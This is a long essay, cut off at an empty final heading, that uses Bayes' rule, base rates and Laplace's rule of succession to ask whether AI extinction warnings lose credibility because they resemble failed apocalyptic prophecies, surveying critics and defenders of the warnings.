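# Does looking like an apocalyptic prophecy make a warning about AI less likely to be true?

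## The question and how Bayes' rule frames it

For more than a decade, some philosophers, computer scientists and employees of AI companies have warned that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. In September 2026 a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, left the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* recounts these warnings and reports that another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent.

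A common reply to warnings about AI is that people have always said the world was ending. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) states, "Dire predictions have accompanied every so-called dangerous advance." Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, told Fox News that the outlook behind the warnings is "a doomsday cult". Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) reports the interview with approval. Others compare the warnings to secular alarms. The political scientist John Mueller lists confident predictions of a third world war, and the computer scientist Ben Recht recalls forecasts from around 1970 that the world would soon run out of food.

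Some of this is only abuse, but it also contains an argument. Thelot (2026) states outright in *The AI Apocalypse* that the warnings should matter less to policymakers because they resemble older prophecies of the end. This treats the resemblance as evidence about whether a warning is true, and the question is how strong that evidence is.

### Where the comparison comes from

Scholars first compared apocalyptic religion with hopes for AI, not warnings about it. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) compares popular science books about robotics with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing and finds three elements in both: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. Its main examples are the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to escape death by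 copying their minds into machines. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) adds a final stage, in which machine minds spread across the universe.

Geraci was describing a promise of salvation, and none of his three elements is a warning. Geraci and Robinson point out that "apocalypse" strictly means a text that reports a divine revelation, but in ordinary speech it means the end of the world, and many people now think about AI in the ordinary sense.

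Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, apply the comparison to the warnings. They read posts, interviews and books by figures such as Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and found people who speak as seers, or whom journalists treat as seers, announcing that a great change is near and telling the public how to meet it. They argue that such speakers re-enact a biblical template, mostly without noticing, and call this template "prophetic memory". They gathered material partly by searching for AI together with words like "apocalypse" and "doomsday", so their study shows that this kind of talk exists but not how common it is. They do not claim that the warnings are false, and leave that question to be settled by what happens.

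### The four features

Four features carry most of the resemblance between AI warnings and failed prophecies.

Imminence is the claim that the harm will come soon, usually within the audience's lifetime. Coxon's "end of the decade" is an example.

Urgency is the claim that the time for preventing the harm is running out, so waiting makes it harder to prevent. Urgency often accompanies imminence, but either can occur without the other. A comet due in eighty years would be an urgent danger but hardly an imminent one if deflecting it took seventy-five years. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) quotes H.G. Wells, who wrote after the Second World War that the end of everything we call life was near and that nobody could evade it. Wells was describing an imminent harm but not an urgent one, because he thought nothing could be done to prevent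 it.

A small group of the alarmed means that a few people claim to see a danger that most others do not see or do not take seriously. The Hebrew Bible has two titles for such a person, *rō'eh* and *ḥōzeh*, both from verbs of seeing. The feature describes a particular warning, not apocalyptic belief in general, which is not rare. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times.

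A call to act asks the audience to do something, such as repent, prepare, sign a treaty or stop building. Thelot describes a six-step pattern in stories about the end of the world, from a corrupted world to a final utopia. The second step is a prophecy that is also a moral call to prepare. Here too there are exceptions. Mueller quotes the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who said in 1979 that the world was moving towards nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it.

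### True and false warnings

A warning is true if the hazard was real, meaning that the harm came or would have come without countermeasures. It is false if the hazard did not exist or was far smaller than the warner claimed.

Under the second half of the first definition, a warning isn't false just because the catastrophe never came. The biblical test was harsher. Lagerkvist and colleagues list three marks of a false prophet: he speaks for the wrong god, he speaks for the right god without a commission, or his predictions fail. By the third mark, a prophet whose listeners changed their ways in time would count as false. Yet they also say that people took hope from having a prophet, even a prophet of doom, because it meant they might still avert the catastrophe. An averted warning, one that looks false afterwards because people acted on it, counts as true under the first definition.

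A warning that AI has a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity within a decade is true if the chance really was near one in ten, and false if it was, say, one in a hundred thousand. A single outcome does little to show which it was. Mueller complains that people who give such warnings have covered themselves, since if nothing happens they can say they were 90 per cent right. He has a point, because a decade without catastrophe would not refute them. Even ten unrelated hazards, each with a real 10 per cent chance of striking, would all pass without harm about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power).

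### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Or, with T for "the warning is true" and E for "the warning has the four features":

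P(T | E) / P(not T | E) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(E | T) / P(E | not T)]

The upright bar means "given", so that P(E | T) is the probability that a warning has the features given that it is true.

The prior odds are the odds that the warning is true before counting the features as evidence. One can estimate them from a base rate, which is the share of true warnings in a reference class (the set of past cases used for comparison). The likelihood ratio is the probability of the features if the warning is true, divided by their probability if it is false. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The posterior odds are the odds after counting the features.

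Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 warnings are true, so the prior is 10 per cent. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the true warnings and 90 per cent of the false ones have all four features. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives odds of about 0.099, which is a probability of about 9 per cent. Counting the warnings gives the same answer, since 80 true warnings and 810 false ones have the features, and 80 out of 890 is about 9 per cent. Even though the resemblance is real and nearly all false warnings show it, it lowers the probability that the warning is true by only about one percentage point.

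If only 9 per cent of true warnings have the features and everything else stays the same, the likelihood ratio is 1 to 10. Then 9 true warnings and 810 false ones have the features, so the probability that a warning with them is true falls to about 1.1 per cent.

| Prior probability | After a likelihood ratio of 0.89 | After a likelihood ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9% | 1.1% |
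| 50% | 47% | 9% |

In both columns, 90 per cent of false warnings have the features. A critic who lists failed prophecies, all of them imminent and urgent, has therefore supplied only the denominator of the ratio. The numerator is the share of true warnings that looked the same, which people who make the everyday charge rarely mention. Recht (2026) comes close to mentioning it in *The Doom Franchise*. He dismisses the AI warnings as the work of a "millenarian death cult", meaning a group that expects a violent end to the present world, and then remarks that their language is close to that of climate activists, with whom he has more sympathy.

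### Three questions inside one charge

"People have always said the world was ending" can mean at least three things, and they belong in different places in the calculation.

The comparison to apocalyptic prophecy can be a claim about the base rate, that warnings of this class do not come true. In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer taw said that beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, have a "consistent 0% success rate". Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, similarly asks of Moravec and Kurzweil why anyone should believe the latest apocalyptic vision when none has yet come true. Both are claims about the prior. No later evidence could change a prior of exactly zero, because zero times any ratio is zero, and in practice taw settles for "very low". How low depends on which past cases go into the class, and people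 disagree about that.

It can also be a statement about the likelihood ratio, that false warnings have the features much more often than true ones do. For this to hold, something about how false warnings arise has to produce the features. As a commenter called Roko wrote under taw's post, sorting cases by visible traits works when those traits go along with the hidden ones that determine the outcome. Recht suggests a possible hidden trait when he says that anxious people band together and read current troubles as signs of the end. If most alarms of this kind start that way, the features would appear whether or not a hazard existed. He doesn't say whether they appear less often when there is one.

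The third meaning concerns the record of past warnings. Saying "always" assumes that this record is complete, or at least a fair sample. Thelot points to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. Such a list can't include a correct prediction, because nobody would survive to record it, and it leaves out warnings of smaller disasters, some of which happened. Gaps like these can distort the base rate, and also the likelihood ratio if the missing warnings looked different from the ones people remember.

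### Counting the features twice

Running the first two questions together can lead to an arithmetical mistake, counting the same evidence twice. A critic might say that apocalyptic warnings almost never come true, and then add that this one is imminent, urgent, confined to a few believers and full of demands. The second remark adds no new evidence, because those features are why the warning was classed as apocalyptic.

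The second set of illustrative numbers shows the size of the error. Of the 1,000 warnings, 819 have the four features and 9 of those are true, so the base rate among warnings with the features is 1.1 per cent. If the critic starts from that figure and multiplies the odds by 1/10 again, the result is about 0.11 per cent, which is ten times too low. Every warning in this group has the features, whether true or false, so both probabilities in the likelihood ratio are 1 and the ratio is 1. The critic can get the correct 1.1 per cent either by starting from all 1,000 warnings and applying the 1/10 ratio once, or by starting from the 819 and not applying it.

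A milder version of the mistake is to treat the four features as independent evidence against a warning. They tend to occur together, because someone who thinks a disaster is near will usually also think that time is short and ask people to act. Suppose each feature alone would halve the odds that the warning is true. Treating the four as independent would cut the odds to a sixteenth of their starting value, but if the features always occurred together, the odds should only be halved. Further articles pointing out the same resemblance don't add evidence either.

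After choosing a reference class, we can still use other kinds of evidence. Geraci grants that Moravec and Kurzweil point to measurable progress in computing. He thinks this is a more promising basis than a vision in the night, though he doubts that the trends will continue as far as they say. Such evidence enters Bayes' rule as another likelihood ratio, which can be larger or smaller than the one for the apocalyptic features.

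One view is that the resemblance is strong evidence against a warning, because urgent warnings of imminent danger from a few alarmed people have a long record of failure and are far more common when there is no hazard. Another is that it is almost no evidence either way, because the people who first noticed a real and near danger would speak the same way. A third is that once someone has examined the argument for AI risk itself, the direct evidence screens off the resemblance, meaning that knowing about the resemblance no longer changes the probability that the warning is true.

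## The view that resemblance is strong evidence against a warning

One of the clearest statements of this view came from within effective altruism, a movement that worries about AI and whose members want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In *The AI messiah*, Briggs (2022) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to imagine a man who announces that God is coming to earth. The man doesn't know when God will arrive. It may take a century or two, or longer, but it might take only twenty years. If people are not ready, they will all die or live in a hell on earth. If they have prepared properly, they will have heaven on earth, and their descendants may spread across the galaxy.

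Briggs claims that most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) have the same form as the man's announcement. He puts "very close to zero weight" on arguments of this form because humanity has heard many such claims, and so far all of them have been wrong. He does not examine the case for AI risk itself, and he accepts that other people may choose a different reference class or find the details convincing.

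Commenters offered counterexamples, including atomic weapons and pandemics. Briggs clarified that he meant claims that a god-like creature is coming, possibly soon, and that we will have heaven on earth if we do the right things first and will perish if we don't. These claims differ somewhat from warnings with the four features. The man in the parable is vague about timing, and he promises a paradise, which none of the four features requires and Coxon's warning doesn't include. Taken strictly, Briggs's base rate applies to people who expect superintelligence to bring either extinction or utopia, and not obviously to someone who only thinks that a badly controlled machine could kill a great many people.

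In a later reply, Briggs said he was as convinced as ever that "messianic" claims about AI are very likely wrong. But he thought that people from cultures shaped by Judaism, Christianity and Islam might express their hopes and fears about AI in this form, and he warned against becoming complacent because the claims are probably wrong. This weakens the argument considerably. If people are expressing an ordinary worry in a familiar religious form, the failure of earlier prophecies is evidence against the arrival of a god-like being and a paradise, but much weaker evidence against the worry.

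### Why surveys of believers count for little

Briggs also says that surveys of experts or leaders in the community making the claim, or in neighbouring communities, would not change his mind much. He finds such evidence circular, and thinks that deferring to the equivalent people in the past would have misled us.

Bayes' rule supports him here. A survey is evidence for a claim only if the answers would probably have been different had the claim been false. In 1844 the followers of the American Baptist preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October. A poll of Millerites that summer would have found widespread agreement that the end was near, whether or not it was, because people who doubted it had little reason to be Millerites. The poll's likelihood ratio would therefore have been close to 1.

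How far this applies to AI depends on whom the survey asks. It applies best to people who entered the field because they already feared AI, and less well to Hinton, who helped build the technology before he warned about it. The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect, argues against deferring even to the builders. He complains that the press has assumed they must know best, and that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research to argue that experts consistently overestimate risks from their own field, and that forecasts quickly become less accurate further into the future.

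Some forecasters have given much lower estimates than Hubinger's 10 per cent. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) describes a study of 89 "superforecasters", people with better than average prediction records, and other experts. It reports that they put the chance of AI causing human extinction by the end of the century at 0.38 per cent, and the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of the population at 2.1 per cent. In 2023, however, a group of nine expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 per cent.

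The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but she also takes the spread of forecasts as a sign that "we are clueless". If she is right that we are clueless, the forecasts should hardly change anyone's prior, and the prior is what Briggs and his critics disagree about.

### Demand for apocalypses

Briggs says these claims fail but does little to explain why people keep making them. Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about industry and society, offers an explanation in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). He writes that people have expected industrial technology to destroy civilisation for as long as anyone alive can remember, and it hasn't. He concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

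He thinks religious millenarianism has similar effects on believers but differs from the modern fear, because those believers expected Christ to transform society into a permanent utopia, whereas people now fear that technology will destroy it. He also finds no popular fear of this kind during the Industrial Revolution, or even after the 1860s, when trains and electric light entered daily life in the cities. The closest was a worry that coal would run out, which did not spread beyond intellectuals. This history contradicts the claim in The Irish Times that dire predictions have accompanied every supposedly dangerous advance.

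Landau-Taylor says the fear became popular only after the First World War. In 1932 the politician Stanley Baldwin told the British Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, with air power as the main cause. That war did bring the bombing of cities, so the hazard was real, but Baldwin had greatly overstated it. The war killed about 7 per cent of Europe's population, which Landau-Taylor says is roughly the share that died in the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century.

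The most persuasive part of the essay is its account of how these fears later changed. People first thought nuclear bombs would end civilisation by blowing up its cities. From 1950 they feared fallout that would make the whole planet radioactive, and in the 1980s they feared nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks out the sun. Fears about industry changed similarly, from overpopulation, exhausted resources and pollution to global warming. When one mechanism lost credibility or went out of fashion, another replaced it, but the conclusion stayed the same. People who were following the evidence should have become less sure of the conclusion each time a reason for it failed.

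Landau-Taylor adds that some scenarios, such as engineered pandemics and self-replicating nanotechnology, never caught on with the public. He thinks this is partly because they fit badly with a story in which industrial civilisation destroys itself through hubris. If so, a scenario's popularity depends more on how well it fits that story than on how dangerous it is. But he doesn't compare the dangers of the popular and unpopular scenarios, so this is only an impression.

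He describes the stages an apocalyptic prediction goes through. Intellectuals first identify something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and this part of the argument is usually sound. Some then use looser arguments to paint a vivid picture of it happening within a decade or two. The careful ones attach caveats, which activists, journalists and novelists leave out. The public waits twenty or thirty years and then loses interest.

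He says the weak point is always the leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon". One of his examples is a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on when AI would transform the world. Cotra assumed a particular path of development because it was simpler to analyse, though she admitted it was "relatively unrealistic". Another example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by forecasters who had to explain that 2027 was only their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. He thinks that without the models and illustrations, what remains is a group of well-informed people with a feeling that it will happen soon. Recht similarly complains that charts and simulations give prophets of doom an "illusory objectivity".

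This is a fair objection to anyone who infers a date from a mere possibility. But an unjustified date can still be right, and Landau-Taylor also gives no reasons for his own claim that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilisation.

The public's loss of interest is even weaker evidence about the hazard. By his account, popular fear of AI took off after ChatGPT's release in 2022, so on his timetable it should fade between 2042 and 2052. But he says people usually drop these fears because they get tired of waiting, and rarely because someone has refuted the core argument. They would get just as tired of waiting for a real catastrophe forty years away.

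He says that each prediction deserves evaluation on its technical merits, and he doesn't tell readers to dismiss warnings about AI because of the kind of warning they are. He accepts that technology's power to destroy increases over time, but he asks for an argument that justifies every critical step.

### What an alarm is worth when alarms come anyway

If people raise alarms whether or not there is danger, hearing one tells us little. A simple model shows how much this demand for alarms matters.

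Suppose that 1 in 100 new technologies could destroy civilisation. When a technology is dangerous, someone notices and raises the alarm 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that public appetite alone produces an alarm about some fraction f of all technologies, dangerous or not, and that the two sources work independently. A dangerous technology then escapes without an alarm only if both sources stay silent:

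P(alarm | danger) = 1 − (1 − f) × (1 − 0.9)

P(alarm | no danger) = f

With a prior of 1 per cent, these give the following results:

| Share of technologies that get an alarm from demand alone (f) | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Probability of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 48% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1% |

This table uses only the existence of an alarm as evidence and leaves out the four features. An alarm raises the probability of danger from 1 per cent to almost 50 per cent when demand is low, but hardly raises it when demand is very high.

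But the ratio never falls below 1, however large f becomes. Demand can make an alarm worthless as evidence of danger, but the alarm would be evidence of safety only if people raised it less often when the danger was real, and Landau-Taylor doesn't claim that they do. In the bottom row, the probability stays at roughly the 1 per cent we started with, and we can learn more only by examining the technology. His advice to judge each prediction on its merits therefore follows from his theory.

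The model also shows how his argument fits with Briggs's. If demand is high, the share of alarms that turn out to be true will be about as low as the share of technologies that are dangerous. Demand therefore helps explain why the base rate of true alarms is low, and a critic who starts from that base rate has already taken demand into account.

Demand can have commercial sources too. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes companies and commentators who exploit a "penchant for apocalypse" to win attention and audiences. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* notes that frightening predictions from AI companies strengthen the case for investing in AI. A company that profits from an alarm has a reason to raise it whether or not the danger is real, which raises f.

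Recht goes further and calls scenarios like *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts", because he thinks they repeat what engineers, executives and investors already plan to build. If he is right, we shouldn't be impressed when parts of them come true. But this also makes them quite unlike Miller's prophecy, because people are spending trillions of dollars to build what the scenarios describe, and his prophecy had no comparable investment behind it. Recht concludes that we should be scared of what the technologists want, which is an odd conclusion for a critic of doom.

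### Two hundred failures and Laplace's rule

Much of this view's everyday appeal comes from the number of past predictions that failed. The editorial board of the website Issues & Insights wrote in *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) that it would be concerned about AI if it had not already heard "countless predictions" of this sort. The Wikipedia list that Thelot cites is more specific, with 200 or more entries, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam.

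A standard way to turn a run of failures into a probability is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. If something has happened s times in n independent trials, and we know nothing else about it except that it could go either way, the probability that it happens next time is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After 200 predictions and no successes this is 1/202, or about 0.5 per cent.

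Laplace assumed that the true success rate, p, could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely at the start. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is tiny unless p is small, so a long run of failures rules out the high values and leaves the low ones. Averaging p over what is left, with both integrals running from 0 to 1, gives the rule for a record without successes:

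∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2)

The effect is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then taking the ordinary proportion, so the answer is never exactly zero. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* also concedes that the zero base rate of human extinction is "only of mild comfort", because the past is a limited guide.

The 0.5 per cent is a best estimate, and the true rate could be higher. If p were 1.5 per cent, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be 0.985 to the 200th power, or about 5 per cent. Any higher rate would make that record even less likely, so 1.5 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound.

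Laplace's method starts by assuming that half of all doomsday prophecies might well come true, which seems strange. A common alternative adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure, and gives a probability of 0.25 per cent. With either method, if we accept the 200 failures as they stand, Briggs's "very close to zero" is a reasonable description.

The result is also close to the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, but neither number is evidence for the other. The superforecasters judged a particular hazard up to 2100 and could use whatever they knew about it, whereas the rule uses only the number of failures.

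Laplace was aware of this limit. In his own example, the sun has risen daily for 5,000 years, and the rule gives odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that it will rise tomorrow. He added that the odds are far greater for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons. Similarly, anyone who knows something about how a prophet arrived at his date, or about how AI systems work, has information that the rule leaves out.

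Only about 180 of the entries on the list have dates that have already passed. The others include a mystic's prediction for the year 5078 and physicists' estimates of when the universe will end. Using 180 instead of 200 raises the answer only to 0.55 per cent.

Some of the failed predictions were also not quite prophecies. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated in the journal Science that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times, the prediction was "not entirely serious", and von Foerster chose the date partly because it was his birthday.

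### How many of the failures are independent

A much larger problem is that the rule requires independent trials, such as tosses of a coin. Once we know the underlying success rate, learning the result of one trial must not change the probability we assign to success in another. The predictions on the list clearly don't meet this condition.

Herbert Armstrong, who founded the Worldwide Church of God, accounts for four entries: he named 1936, then moved the date to 1943, 1972 and 1975. The preacher Harold Camping also has four, two in the 1990s and two in 2011. Charles Taze Russell and the groups that grew out of his movement, including the Jehovah's Witnesses, have six between 1874 and 1975. Unconnected people also shared premises, such as the belief that the world would end 6,000 years after its creation. Believers arrived at 1862, 1975 or 1997, depending on when they thought the creation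 had happened.

If the premise is false, every prediction that depends on it will fail. After Armstrong's first date passed, we learned little from the failure of his second, and less from the failure of his fourth. Counting all four as separate trials overstates the evidence, because they depended on the same premise.

If the 200 predictions come from only 20 independent traditions, the rule gives 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent, and the upper bound rises to about 14 per cent. The number 20 is illustrative, and the right number depends on how finely one divides the traditions. The choice greatly affects how much further evidence a person would need to raise their estimate to Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent. The last column below shows the required strength of that evidence as a likelihood ratio.

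| Independent failures | Estimate for the next prediction | 95% upper bound | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 22 |
| 20 | 4.5% | 14% | 2.3 |
| 8 | 10% | 31% | 1 (no further evidence) |

A ratio of 22 takes strong evidence, but fairly modest evidence could supply 2.3.

The row with eight failures comes from Landau-Taylor's history. He describes about eight popular technological apocalypses before AI: the interwar fear of modern weapons, three versions of nuclear doom, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. Counting eight separate failures is generous, because he says some of these fears grew out of others. The row also counts pollution as a plain failure, although he says that rich countries solved the problem by requiring industry to clean up.

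The two main arguments for this view are therefore hard to combine. Most of the failed predictions are religious, and Landau-Taylor sets those apart from modern fears of technology. His explanation of why false alarms keep appearing is based on the modern fears, and there have been too few of them to give a very low base rate. A critic who wants to use the 0.5 per cent figure has to defend putting AI researchers in the same class as Armstrong and Camping.

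Thelot tries to do this by treating the AI warnings as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". If the warnings are a modern version of the old tradition, that tradition's failures count directly against them. But if they start from a new premise, such as an argument about how capable machines will behave, the relevant record is how often new traditions have turned out to be right, which gives a smaller number of trials. The similarities Thelot lists fit either account, since people can describe a new danger in old language. *Memetic Judo #1*, which defends the AI warnings, accepts the argument from failed prophets as "technically valid, yet weak", a rule of thumb for people who have not yet looked at the evidence.

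## The view that resemblance says almost nothing

Many defenders of the AI warnings reply that a true warning would look the same. Suppose a great harm really is coming within a few decades. Whoever notices it before most people do will correctly say that it is near and ask others to act before it is too late. Their warning will have all four features and still be true. If true warnings have these features about as often as false ones, the resemblance hardly changes the odds that a warning is true.

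Accepting this argument doesn't commit anyone to fearing AI. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million can agree with every step and keep that estimate.

### What any warning has to contain

The argument works better for some features than for others, and best for the call to act, which is almost part of what a warning is. People who believe that a disaster is coming, and that others could prevent it, will normally ask them to. Wells and Morgenthau made no such appeal because they thought nothing would help, but someone could reach that conclusion about a real hazard as easily as about an imaginary one.

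Urgency adds little evidence for or against a warning once we know that the warner thinks the harm is near. Preventing a large harm usually takes years, so anyone who sincerely expects one within ten years will say that time is short. A swindler will say so too, because listeners who have time to think may notice the deception.

Warnings about real hazards also tend to start with a small group, often the people who work closest to the hazard. There are probably a hundred lone cranks for every lone discoverer, but that affects the base rate. If 10 discoverers and 990 cranks all begin with few supporters, then having few supporters is common to every case, true or false, and its likelihood ratio is 1. The prior of 1 per cent already includes the cranks.

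This holds only at the beginning, however. As evidence comes in and other specialists check it, more people should come to believe in a real hazard. We learn little if few people accept a warning in its first year, but much more if few accept it forty years later, after many qualified people have looked, unless the harm would leave no evidence until it struck.

Imminence is the feature most likely to separate true warnings from false ones. A real hazard can be near or far in the future, but a false prophet gains from naming a near date, since hardly anyone will change their life over a disaster thousands of years away. The difference may be smaller for technology, because people tend to notice a machine's dangers when somebody is about to build it, and so true warnings about machines will often be imminent too.

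Because the features overlap, we can't simply multiply four separate ratios. We can take them in order and ask how much each one adds once we know the ones before it:

ratio for all four = (imminence) × (small group, given imminence) × (urgency and a call to act, given both)

Suppose that 40 per cent of true warnings and 80 per cent of false ones concern an imminent danger. Of these, 70 per cent of the true warnings and 90 per cent of the false ones come from a small group. Among the warnings with both features, 95 per cent of each kind are urgent and call for action. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 × 0.78 × 1, or about 0.39, which lowers a prior of 10 per cent to about 4 per cent. If imminence were equally common in true and false warnings, the result would be about 8 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but the difference between the two results is why a defender of this view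 needs to address near dates.

### Near dates that pass

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that nobody knows whether 100 mg is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens with 250 mg and 500 mg. By now the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor was never wrong, because he said only that the next dose might be dangerous. Careful people warn before a danger is certain, so the harm often won't happen the first few times.

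How much trust a warner should lose when nothing happens depends on how confident the warning was. Alexander's example is the fear that sending new weapons to Ukraine might provoke Vladimir Putin into using a nuclear bomb. He compares a theory on which each new weapon carries a 2 per cent chance of this with a theory on which the chance is zero, and starts with even odds. After three weapons and no bomb, the probability of the first theory has fallen only from 50 to 48.5 per cent. The same calculation for more confident warnings gives very different results:

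| Chance of harm the warner claims each time | Probability that the warner is right after 3 safe outcomes | After 10 safe outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | about 1 in 10 billion |

In every row, the alternative is that there is no danger at all, and the two start out equally likely.

Critics of the AI warnings can point to some confident predictions that failed. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2025 book, once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". A claim like that belongs near the bottom of the table, and anyone who trusted Yudkowsky's dates should have trusted them much less by 2011. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares him with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who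 predicted disaster from overpopulation, and asks for the latest date at which Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong. That is a fair question for someone who is nearly certain of disaster. Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent per decade can't name such a date, but should accept that each decade without disaster is slight evidence against their view.

Alexander limits his defence to risks that grow, as the risk from a drug grows with the dose. He contrasts this with a pundit who says before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. There is no reason for that chance to rise with each election, so after her repeated failures listeners should return to whatever they believed before they heard her. He puts AI with the drug because it will eventually become powerful. Most of his opponents would grant that, but it is much less obvious that every sufficiently powerful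 AI is lethal, as every drug is at some dose.

### Coffee and Rutherford

Alexander attacked the appeal to past false alarms more directly in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). Someone had posted an online thread citing people's past fear of coffee, which turned out to be safe, as a reason not to fear AI. Alexander compared this to arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

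He then looks for a better version of the argument in two rules that the coffee story might stand for. The first is that technologies rarely go wrong, but people argue in the same way from overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. The second is that the world never ends, but those alarms were about mass death, which has happened, as in the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. One reader replied that a sceptic would say nobody predicted these long in advance. If so, they are poor examples, because a disaster that nobody foresaw doesn't count as a warning that came true.

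Another possibility is that the story reminds people of other panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games, and so suggests that people worry too easily. Alexander answers with a list of things people worried about too little, including tobacco, leaded petrol, the painkiller OxyContin and the tensions in Europe before 1914. A critic using this reminder would have to show that panics are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander thinks nobody has shown this and that it may be impossible.

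The count he asks for differs slightly from the one needed to apply Bayes' rule. If a poison kills thousands of people before anyone suspects it, we learn that people can worry too little, but nothing about how often warnings are right. For that we need dangers that somebody warned about at the time. To get the likelihood ratio, we also need to know how many of those warnings had the four features.

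His argument about chosen examples is stronger. If someone looking for reasons to expect a Russian victory tells us that Russia has good tanks, we learn very little, because perhaps a hundred things matter in a war and Russia was bound to be better at one of them. The fact would be slightly stronger evidence if it came from someone who had picked a topic at random.

The same reasoning applies to lists of false alarms. Suppose we want to know whether 50 or 90 per cent of past alarms were false. One false alarm drawn at random from a long and complete list favours the higher figure by 1.8 to 1 (0.9 divided by 0.5). Ten random draws, all false, would favour it by about 357 to 1. But a critic who goes looking for ten false alarms will find them whichever figure is correct, so ten chosen examples favour neither.

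Alexander admits that his own side argues this way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks advanced AI could be very dangerous, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could release it. Alexander had admired this as a warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. He now sees that it has the same form as the coffee story, since one expert's mistake about atoms doesn't show that other experts are mistaken about AI. At most, it refutes people who are 100 per cent certain that superintelligence is impossible, and few people are.

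He ends without finding a version of the coffee argument that satisfies him. One of his readers suggested that people might really be using the rule that most threats don't come true when the person describing them gains from being believed. This rule is better than the coffee story because it explains why false warnings would have the features. A salesman needs the danger to seem close and the purchase to seem urgent. The rule fits an AI company looking for investors better than it fits Hinton, who left his job to speak.

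### The physicist, the doctor and the scout

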